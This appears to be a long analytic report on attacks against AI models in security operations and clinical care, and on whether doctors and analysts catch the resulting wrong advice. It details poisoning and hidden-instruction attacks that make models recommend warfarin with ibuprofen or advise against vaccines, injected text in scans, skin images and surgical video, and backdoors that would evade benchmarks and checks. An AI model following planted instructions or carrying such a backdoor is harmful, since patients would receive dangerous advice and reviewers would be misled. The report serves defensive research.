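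Restricting an agent to reversible steps causes the least delay. The agent could isolate a laptop immediately and reconnect it after 30 minutes unless an analyst confirms the isolation. A mistake would then interrupt one employee's work for half an hour. But if the agent is right and no analyst confirms the isolation in time, the intruder gets his connection back. Some steps are also less reversible than they seem. Restoring the old DNS records doesn't retrieve email that has already gone to the attacker, and removing a flawed version of a program doesn't remove whatever he installed while it was running.

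Limiting how many machines an agent can isolate per hour would prevent it from shutting down a whole company. It would also restrict the agent's response to malware that spreads to hundreds of machines within an hour, when automatic isolation is most valuable.

Confirmation from a second source takes longer and would hold up many actions. In Barnes's figures, a rule against containment without trusted evidence about the target would have stopped 46% to 62% of the models' actions. Only about three in ten actions were wrong, so the rule would also have stopped some correct ones, at least until the model looked up the evidence. Merely making a model wait doesn't achieve the same thing. Sonnet 4.5 took more than twice as many steps as GPT-5.2 before acting, but almost the same share of its actions followed trusted evidence (39% against 38%).

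The second source also has to be independent. Santos-Grueiro found that one planted sentence can reach a model through several tools and look like agreement between them. Sometimes there is no second source. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned no records. A strict rule requiring a second source would therefore leave a machine connected because its logs were missing, even though an intruder may have caused the gap.

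Human approval can add far more delay, because the agent has to wait for its request to reach the front of the queue. At Capita, isolating one computer took more than two days. Even with enough staff, careful approval takes a lot of analysts' time. If each request took the 75 minutes that Kohgadai's respondents reported for a thorough investigation, ten requests a day would take 12.5 hours.

A quick glance takes less work but may not catch much. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that their agents often added accurate details that weren't in the planted text, such as the exact version of the server software, to the attacker's false diagnosis. An analyst who checked those details would find them correct and might approve the repair.

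Teams can reserve the slower checks for actions where a mistake would do serious harm. For example, an agent might isolate laptops by itself but need a person's approval to isolate a hospital's main server or change its DNS records. The drawback is that an intruder who reached that server at night would keep their access until someone could be woken to approve the isolation.

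## Diagnosis and treatment: wrong tests, drugs and readings

In patient care, a model usually recommends a test, recommends a drug or describes a scan, and a person acts on the answer. An attacker who wants to harm patients therefore needs the model to produce harmful advice that looks reasonable enough to follow. Researchers have produced such advice both by altering the model and by planting text in its input.

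### Tampered advice on vaccines, drugs and tests

The broadest experiment on altered medical models is *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, by Yang, Jin and colleagues. They had GPT-4 shorten 1,200 discharge notes from a hospital's critical care units, then used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each patient, a model had to suggest a diagnosis and a drug, list the tests needed for a diagnosis, and judge whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine.

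The researchers tried two attacks. In the first, they gave the model hidden instructions, as a company could if it built a medical assistant on somebody else's model and didn't show users the instructions it had added. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on harmful answers written under such instructions, so that it learned to give similar answers without the instructions. For comparison, they fine-tuned a clean copy on normal answers to the same notes.

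| Share of test patients for whom the model recommended it | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, clean | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| MRI | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
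| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |

Hidden instructions worked about as well and needed no training. They cut the original GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88.1% to 6.5% and raised its recommendations of the dangerous combination from 1.0% to 61.2%.

Llama-3.3 70B was much more vulnerable to the drug attack than GPT-4o, and also more vulnerable than the older Llama 2 models. GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4, so newer models weren't reliably safer. All of these models are now old, and the study can't show whether the same holds for current ones.

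The table shows how often the advice changed, not how many patients it would have harmed. Some of the extra scans might have been merely wasteful. The notes date from 2001 to 2012, so they contain no doctors' decisions about Covid-19 vaccines to compare with the model's. Untampered models also varied widely in how often they recommended the vaccine. The original Llama-2 70B recommended it for only 8.0% of patients, fewer than the poisoned GPT-4o did. A low rate therefore doesn't prove tampering, and the evidence for an effect comes from comparing poisoned and clean copies of the same model.

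The results mostly carried over to 200 patient summaries from published medical articles. The main exception was GPT-4's vaccine advice, which hidden instructions changed much less. Those instructions steered the model towards arguing from possible complications, which was easier when patients were still in hospital or had just left. The published summaries often included the outcome of treatment, which made that argument less plausible. The effects of fine-tuning depended less on the kind of patient record.

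### Ordinary advice for the wrong patient

The dangerous combination was ibuprofen, a common painkiller, and warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Together they can cause serious internal bleeding. Yang and colleagues also found answers that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease, even though it can reduce blood flow to the kidneys and damage them further. Other answers suggested MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The scanner's magnetic field can interfere with some pacemakers, and an unconscious patient can't tell staff they have one.

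Ibuprofen and MRI scans are ordinary recommendations for most patients, but another fact in the patient's record, such as a kidney problem or an implant, can make them dangerous. A doctor who knows that fact may reject the advice at once, but the tampered model that gave the advice may also have left the fact out of the summary she reads.

Besides the doctor's review, hospitals have other safeguards against both mistakes. Prescribing software often warns about drug interactions, and staff normally check for implants before an MRI. Advice against a vaccine faces fewer checks, because nobody has to order or dispense anything for it to take effect.

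Wrong advice can also come with believable reasons. When untampered models advised against the vaccine, they typically cited severe chronic illness, a weakened immune system, possible side effects or a patient's inability to consent. Any of these might be valid for a particular patient, so a poisoned model can cite them without sounding odd.

### What the benchmark scores conceal

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a clean and a poisoned copy of GPT-4o for each task, then tested the copies on three of the question sets that Alber and colleagues had used. They report that poisoning caused little or no loss of general medical ability.

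| Task used for fine-tuning | MedQA, clean → poisoned | MedMCQA, clean → poisoned | PubMedQA, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Drug advice | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Test advice | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

Most of the gaps are small, and the model poisoned to recommend unnecessary tests scored slightly higher than its clean copy on all three sets. But the drug-poisoned model lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary across samples of questions, is about 2.1 points, so the drop is unlikely to be chance.

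The drug-poisoned model's lower score on PubMedQA could still have a cause other than poison, because fine-tuning for different tasks also affects the scores. The three clean models scored between 61.6% and 67.7% on that set, and the drug-poisoned model was only just below the lowest of them. The vaccine-poisoned model's loss of 3.7 points on MedMCQA is better evidence of damage, because it is nearly four times its standard error and the clean models' scores on that set were within 1.3 points of each other.

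Poisoning probably did some harm to the model's general ability, but a hospital choosing a model couldn't have detected it. The poisoned model scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, and the hospital would have had no clean copy to show that the score should have been 67.7%. A clean model tuned for another task scored nearly the same, at 61.6%.

A better test would be to run the model on a few hundred old patient notes and count its recommendations. These models gave altered advice throughout the test set, so a hospital would probably notice if one recommended ibuprofen with warfarin for 60% of patients.

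A backdoor would be much harder to notice. If the same harmful drug advice appeared only for patients with a trigger found in 2% of records, the overall rate of the dangerous combination would rise from 0.5% to about 1.7%. A trigger of the same frequency would raise MRI recommendations from 45.5% to about 46.5%. Yang and colleagues discuss triggers in their introduction but didn't plant one. Their experiment shows that a model can learn to give fluent, harmful medical advice, but it didn't test whether a model can learn to give that advice only for chosen patients.

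### Why some attacks need far more poison than others

As Yang and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the fine-tuning data, harmful recommendations became more common for every task. The effect levelled off for CT scans and X-rays when about 75% of the examples were poisoned, but kept growing for vaccines and ultrasound. These shares are far larger than that of the 250 documents that made models of every size produce gibberish.

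| Study | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Yes | 250 pretraining documents | Reliable at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a chosen command | Yes, a rare one | 2,500 pretraining documents | 1.4% of requests, after clean training |
| Alber and colleagues | False claims about vaccines | No | 2,000 pretraining articles | Probably five more harmful passages per hundred |
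| Hillel and colleagues | False facts | No | 200 of 2,000 feedback examples | 97% of multiple-choice trials |
| Yang and colleagues | Unnecessary CT scans and X-rays | No | About 75% of fine-tuning examples | Little further gain from more poison |

Part of the contrast comes from comparing a percentage with a count. If the training set stayed at 1,000 examples, 75% is 750 examples, which is only three times 250. The percentage and the count would then have risen together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. The 75% is also the point where adding more poisoned examples stopped helping the attack, and an attacker might be satisfied with much less.

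A more likely reason for the remaining difference is that the medical attack had no trigger, so its clean and poisoned examples gave conflicting answers to the same question about similar patients. If GPT-4o reproduced the mixture, poisoning a share *s* of the examples would make it recommend the dangerous combination for about 60.2%·*s* + 0.5%·(1 − *s*) of patients. That is 6.5% when a tenth of the data is poisoned and about 30% when half is. The levelling off for CT scans and X-rays shows that real models don't follow this formula exactly, but the formula explains why the share would matter.

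Clean examples do little to dilute poisoned ones that contain a trigger, because the trigger keeps the two from conflicting. Hillel and colleagues' false facts had no trigger, but the other 90% of the examples presumably didn't cover those facts, so they didn't conflict with them either.

Yang and colleagues' alternative explanation is that complicated medical tasks need more poisoned data than simple ones. Hu and colleagues' result gives this some support, and both explanations may be right. Telling them apart would require planting the same medical advice with and without a trigger and varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples independently.

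The proportion of poisoned training examples matters most to an insider who can alter only part of a hospital's data, because someone who uploads their own model to a public hub can poison every example.

### Chatbots that recommend thalidomide

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, studied unaltered models that advise patients directly. They wrote 12 scenarios, ranging from a person with diabetes who might be offered red ginseng to a pregnant woman with nausea who might be offered thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. They ran three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) through each scenario three times with planted text and three times without it.

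Each conversation had six turns. In the attacked versions, a program added text to the patient's request for treatment before the model received it. The added text fitted the patient's circumstances for the milder recommendations and contained invented research or treatment guidelines for most of the dangerous ones.

The model's next reply contained the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations, an attack success rate of 94.4%. The same recommendation appeared in 3.7% of the conversations without planted text. All 45 attacks that promoted ginseng succeeded, but the success rate is still 90.5% without them.

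GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe advice every time, including recommending thalidomide in all six attempts. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts but gave the unsafe advice in 30 of its 36 conversations. The paper reports a slightly lower success rate for its most harmful scenarios (91.7%) than for the next level down (93.3%), but its list of scenarios suggests it swapped the two figures.

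When the simulated patients asked whether the treatment was safe, the model still gave the unsafe recommendation in its follow-up advice in 69.4% of the attacked conversations. The rate was 38.9% for Claude 3 Haiku and above 80% for the other two models. Some of the persistent opioid advice would have occurred anyway, since the models repeated mildly inappropriate recommendations in 10 of 36 opioid conversations without an attack.

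In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five conversations with the planted text, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. None recommended it without that text. With only five attempts per model, the true rate for GPT-5 could be as low as about 50%, which would still be alarming.

### Could the planted text reach a model in a clinic?

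In the main experiment, the researchers' own program inserted the text, so the result doesn't show how an attacker would insert it. In the test on leading models, simulated malicious code in the user's browser added hidden text to the first message before sending it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a compromised browser extension or plug-in could do this.

An attacker who controls the browser could plausibly plant text in the messages that a patient at home, or a doctor, sends to a chatbot. Attacking a tool inside a hospital's record system would be harder, because the attacker would have to compromise the software that passes messages to the model. An attacker who controls the browser could also skip the model and change the answer on the screen, but planted text leads the model to adapt the bad advice to the patient and produce arguments for it when she asks questions.

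The 94.4% therefore measures how readily the models accept false text once an attacker can alter the conversation, not how often clinics would suffer such an attack. For the advice to cause harm, the patient must also be able to get the recommended product and take it. Many countries tightly restrict thalidomide, so few pregnant women could get it on a chatbot's recommendation, but anyone can buy ginseng and take it in place of proper treatment.

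A document from outside the hospital is a more practical route for an attack, because a model that summarizes records has to read it. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 50 discharge letters and gave the letters to Google's Gemma 3 27B. One set was meant to make the model leave diagnoses, abnormal results and medicines out of its summary, and the other to make it favour two particular drugs when recommending treatment for high blood pressure.

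The model recommended nifedipine, one of the two drugs, in 35 of 50 cases when the instructions looked like a hospital's style guide, and in all 50 when they imitated the formatting of the model's own system instructions. It never recommended nifedipine after reading a clean letter. With the style-guide version, 30 of the 50 answers cited an institutional prescribing note, a clue that the instructions had influenced them. No answer contained such a clue with the other version.

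Nifedipine does treat high blood pressure, so many of those patients might have come to no harm. The attack would suit somebody who wanted to sell more of a drug, and it would harm patients for whom another drug was better. The reassuring summaries are more worrying. In one example, the clean summary named a kidney cancer, and the manipulated one contained only general reassurance. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers flagged almost none of the omissions, but they had little chance of noticing them because they hadn't seen the original letters.

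### Hidden text in cancer images

Many current models read images as well as text, including any words in the image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used this to make models overlook cancer. They collected images from 18 patients with confirmed malignant lesions. Half were CT, MRI or ultrasound images of the liver, and the rest were skin photographs, endoscopy images of the digestive tract and microscope slides. They planted an instruction to describe the organ as healthy in the typed request, in the image itself or in an image given to the model just before.

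| Model, tested June to September 2024 | Lesions missed without planted text | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attack success rate here is the increase in missed lesions, which was largest for GPT-4o at 67 percentage points. Tiny or faint text, which a person would easily overlook, worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text worked much less well on the two Claude models.

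Patients often bring scans from an outside clinic on a disc, or the clinic sends them through a server. Clusmann and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter an image before it reaches the hospital's protected systems, or on its way from the hospital to the company that runs the model. Altering an image requires less control than rewriting a live conversation. But each model in the experiment saw a single image, whereas a real CT scan has many slices, and a radiologist normally looks at them too. Every image also contained cancer, so the study couldn't measure how often the models would report cancer in a healthy patient.

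### One false word on a picture of a mole

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have done no better in a similar test. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, gave 52 magnified skin images, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles, to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They used the models in April 2026 through their public websites. They then added a one-word wrong diagnosis, either in small letters in a corner of the image or in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a picture.

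The models' accuracy fell from about 60% to between 0% and 1.9%. The word was always wrong, so accuracy near zero means the models repeated it almost every time. The word worked just as well in the metadata, where nobody looking at the picture could have seen it.

Even without the attack, the models did poorly on a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that can barely tell a melanoma from a mole has little basis for rejecting a false written diagnosis, and one that reads skin images well might resist better. The poor baseline also limits how much extra harm the attack could do. Before the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized 16 of 26 melanomas, GPT-5.4 recognized 10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized only 4, missing the other 22. The false diagnosis made the models miss nearly all the melanomas they had recognized.

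Güler and colleagues call their design a worst case because the attacker must know each diagnosis to reverse it. But an attacker who only wanted melanomas to be missed could mark every image "benign" without knowing any diagnosis.

Asking the models again did not protect against altered images. On clean images, the models changed their answer at least once in three attempts in 15% to 25% of cases. On altered images, they gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Their descriptions of other features, such as the lesion's location on the body, also stayed much the same, so a report on an altered image looked like any other.

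The same failure could happen by accident. A screenshot from a teaching file may still show a diagnosis, and exporting an image from a hospital system can add labels or keep an old file name. The EKFZ for Digital Health, a research centre in Dresden, reports that text in medical images can worsen a model's judgement, based on a 2025 study of accidental cases in pathology. Hospitals that remove stray text from images would therefore prevent some accidental errors as well as attacks.

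### Missed bleeding in surgical video

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on 100 short clips from operations and colonoscopies. The tasks included spotting bleeding, polyps, and sponges or needles left in the patient. The researchers added a caption to the video that imitated a false result from an automatic detection system.

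With the caption on screen throughout, average accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A caption in only the first frame lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy to 44%, and a caption in only the last frame lowered it to 39%. Most clips contained 750 frames, so a person watching the video would probably miss a caption in a single frame.

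In the bleeding test, a false all-clear reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection rate from 100% to 77% and o4-mini-high's from 80% to 50%. Text disguised as a reading from the surgical equipment was just as effective against o4-mini-high but less effective against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack also made models report bleeding where there was none.

A surgeon watching the operation can see heavy bleeding without a model's help. The danger is greater for things the team might rely on software to count or notice, such as a sponge left in the abdomen or a small polyp. The percentages are rough because the clips were short and carefully chosen, and most tasks had ten. Zhang and colleagues also say there is little evidence about how common such attacks are in practice.

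### When the model and its tool are both wrong

Some newer systems combine a model with other tools, which seems to provide a second opinion. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, tested one that classifies skin lesions as cancerous or not. A search tool finds the five most similar images with known diagnoses and gives the majority diagnosis as its answer. A language model then examines the picture and the search results and gives its own answer. If the two answers differ, the system can warn the user.

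The researchers put faint text with a false diagnosis on the lesion in each of 344 test images, and ran the system with two small open models. The text often misled both the search tool and the language model. Because the system allows only two answers, two wrong answers are always the same, so the user gets no warning. The share of faulty cases that a comparison can catch is

*R* = (cases with one wrong answer) / (cases with at least one wrong answer).

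This share depended on whether the search tool cropped the picture to the lesion before searching, a detail few buyers would ask about. With cropping, both answers were wrong in 55% of all cases and *R* was 29%. With the whole picture, both were wrong in 35% of all cases and *R* was 57%. The tool shrinks every picture before searching, which made the text on a whole picture too small to read, whereas cropping first kept it legible.

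On clean images, the two versions were almost equally accurate (77.2% and 76.6%), so a hospital running an ordinary test would have no reason to prefer one. Which version is safer also depends on where the attacker puts the text. When the researchers moved it from the lesion to the margin, both answers were wrong in at most 9% of cases with either version, because the tool either cropped the text out or shrank it until it was unreadable.

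## Whether doctors and analysts catch the wrong advice

A doctor usually reviews a compromised model's advice before it reaches a patient. Researchers can test how well doctors catch bad advice without tampering with a model, because doctors see only the answer and can't tell whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake produced it. The researchers write wrong advice, show it to doctors or analysts, and measure how much worse the participants' decisions become.

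### Wrong diagnoses in half the cases

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half the physicians received the suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

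| Measure | Sound advice on all six cases | Wrong advice on three | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both measures are averages over all six cases, so they understate the harm from wrong advice, which the second group received on only three. If that group did as well as the first on the other three, its loss on the cases with wrong advice was twice the average gap. The adjusted gap of 14.0 points would then mean a loss of 28 points on those cases, and the loss for first-choice diagnoses would be about 37 points. The unadjusted figures give losses of 23 and 29 points.

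Consulting the model was optional for the physicians, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. If the wrong advice harmed only those who read it, their loss was closer to 40 points.

Every physician had access to the model, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. A review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study in which wrong AI advice pushed 223 health professionals' accuracy significantly below its usual level. Every physician in the trial had also taken the training, so, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial shows that training didn't prevent the harm, but not that it was useless. The written cases also lacked one of a clinic's safeguards, because no test result could come back and contradict a wrong diagnosis.

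### Trust built by correct answers

In an earlier study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

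| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The gaps in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions include any help from the right ones, so they overstate how much the wrong ones lowered accuracy. All 27 radiologists began with ten correct suggestions, and the study can't show how much that start added to their trust. Sánchez notes that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than 12 in 40.

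That high error rate might make a compromised model look less dangerous than it is. A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 has many chances to learn that the system is unreliable. A model with a backdoor would give correct suggestions, as the system did in the first ten cases, perhaps for months. Health Imaging reports that the researchers worry radiologists who come to trust such a system may stop questioning its results.

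Doctors could reasonably trust a compromised model after checking many of its answers. A doctor who has checked *n* answers and found no mistakes can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*, which is 0.6% after 500 answers. This assumes that future patients resemble the ones she has checked. If the trigger for the wrong advice occurs in one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 had it. Her trust would be misplaced only for the few patients the attacker had chosen.

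Doctors defer to people as well as machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount. Warning doctors about computers may therefore address only part of the problem.

### Findings that the model leaves out

A compromised model can also cause harm by failing to flag a tumour. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

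Because the study compared the readers with their own unaided performance, the 32-point drop is a better estimate of the damage than the gaps in Dratsch and colleagues' study. The estimate is still rough because it comes from ten readers and a test set with unusually many AI errors.

The readers could see the whole image, but a doctor who reads only a model's summary of a record can't see what the summary left out.

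### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a model may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant ran during all of them, but the physicians could see its suggestions in only 140.

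When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where she could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) where she couldn't. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a margin of error from about −3 to 37, so it could be chance. Overall, the assistant helped, and the share of consultations in which at least one of the physician's diagnoses was correct rose from 62% to 75%. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, took part in the study.

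The 40% suggests that the assistant and the physicians tended to make the same mistakes, presumably because the researchers had chosen difficult cases. An attacker's error may not resemble a doctor's own. Doctors rarely choose to combine ibuprofen with warfarin, so if a compromised model recommends it and they agree, the model caused nearly all of that agreement. But doctors are also more likely to notice such an unusual recommendation. An attacker might do best with an error that a tired doctor could have made herself, which would also make it hard for investigators to prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

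### Evidence from working hospitals

Doctors may be more careful when a real patient is in the room. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. In two of the three groups, a chatbot interviewed the patient first, then gave the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

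Tao and colleagues looked for signs that specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at telling specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from their notes on patients who hadn't. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's text.

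The result is good evidence that the chatbot didn't change the notes much, but weak evidence that the specialists would catch a wrong diagnosis, because nobody planted errors in the reports. A specialist who accepts a correct suggestion writes the same diagnosis as one who worked it out alone, so the notes might not show whether the specialists followed the chatbot.

The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of the cases that the researchers compared. For history, diagnosis and tests alike, the two disagreed in at most 5.7% of cases, and where they neither agreed nor disagreed, the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. So when both recorded a diagnosis, they agreed at least 92% of the time. That could mean that both were usually right or that the specialists usually accepted the chatbot's diagnosis.

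Doctors had little time to catch wrong advice. On average, they spent 15 seconds reading the chatbot's report before a consultation of about three minutes. If a backdoor had produced wrong diagnoses for 2% of the 1,380 patients who used the chatbot, it would have affected about 28 people, probably too few to change how the notes looked overall.

A trial in which doctors ignored good advice is better evidence that they think for themselves. According to Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians would have scored much higher if they had copied its answers. This independence would give some protection against a compromised model, but these physicians also missed most of the benefit of a sound one.

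### Warnings from other models

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make doctors more selective about AI advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three models of different families.

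The group with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, it was about 15 points on each, or roughly half the loss estimated from the first trial. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and probably different cases. The physicians also saw both kinds of warning together, so it's unclear which one helped.

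The traffic light's reliability depends on the models behind it. Suppose three uncompromised models each score a wrong suggestion 20 out of 100. The average is 20, which would presumably produce a red light. If an attacker has compromised one of the three and it gives a score of 100, the average rises to 47. With two compromised models, the average is 73, and the doctor might see green.

Hidden text in a discharge letter could mislead all four models that read it, so an attacker might not need to compromise any of them.

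Poisoned models can score nearly as well as clean ones on medical benchmarks, so an accurately reported score could lead a doctor to trust a compromised model more.

### Explanations and evidence that people can check

A doctor might catch more errors if she could see the model's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without a model, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

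| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no model | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

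The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time whether or not they saw the reasoning. The reasoning group did better largely because it followed correct advice more often and GPT-4 was correct more often in that format.

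The list did much worse, which is worrying because a list of possible causes is a common way to support diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage doctors from thinking of a sixth. An attacker who removed heart failure from such a list would benefit from that effect. But the difference may come partly from which cases GPT-4 got wrong, since its top answer was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases with the list and in four or five with the other formats.

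GPT-4's mistakes weren't attempts to deceive, and they may have been visible in its reasoning. But a poisoned model can give reasons that would be valid for a different patient. Sánchez and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* both warn that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping*, people also defer more when an answer is harder to check.

Dratsch suggests other safeguards in a press release from RSNA, a radiology society: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities would do little against a compromised model that assigns a high probability to the attacker's answer.

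Evidence from outside the model is more useful, provided it is quick to check. A doctor can check the claim that a patient takes no blood thinners by opening the medication list, but she has to repeat much of the diagnosis to check an explanation of why heart failure is unlikely. Sánchez suggests this is one reason AI has helped more with marking suspicious spots on images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea directly.

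*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant the researchers built to investigate alerts and draft reports for a university's security operations centre. At first it presented its findings as text, and the analysts used it on only three alerts in more than four weeks. One analyst insisted on repeating every search by hand. After the researchers had the assistant attach screenshots of the original web pages and logs, the analysts used it on 105 more alerts over the next two months and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of their reports.

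The language model couldn't produce images, so it couldn't forge a screenshot, but it selected what to look up. A compromised version could look up a harmless address instead of the suspicious one and attach a genuine screenshot of the result.

### What analysts do with a false all-clear

Few experiments have been done with security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there is little research on how trust signals affect analysts' decisions. *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025) compared two exploratory focus groups and found that a model improved routine decisions but could increase automation bias. In simulated triage, *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could lead analysts to over-reliance or lasting scepticism. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security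 Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes a larger trial that randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without a commercial tool, but the trial set out to measure gains in speed and accuracy.

The best evidence on wrong advice comes from a Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw verdicts and explanations from Microsoft's triage agent, and a control group of 52 worked without AI.

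The agent had made no mistakes on the sampled emails, so Bono created some. In each analyst's queue, he changed the agent's verdict on one malicious email to harmless and attached the kind of reassuring explanation the agent gives for harmless emails. He also put a false warning on one harmless email. To the analyst, this looks much like a compromised model that can justify its verdict.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' error | With the agent | Without AI |
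|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly marked harmless | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Malicious, correctly marked malicious | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly marked harmless | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |

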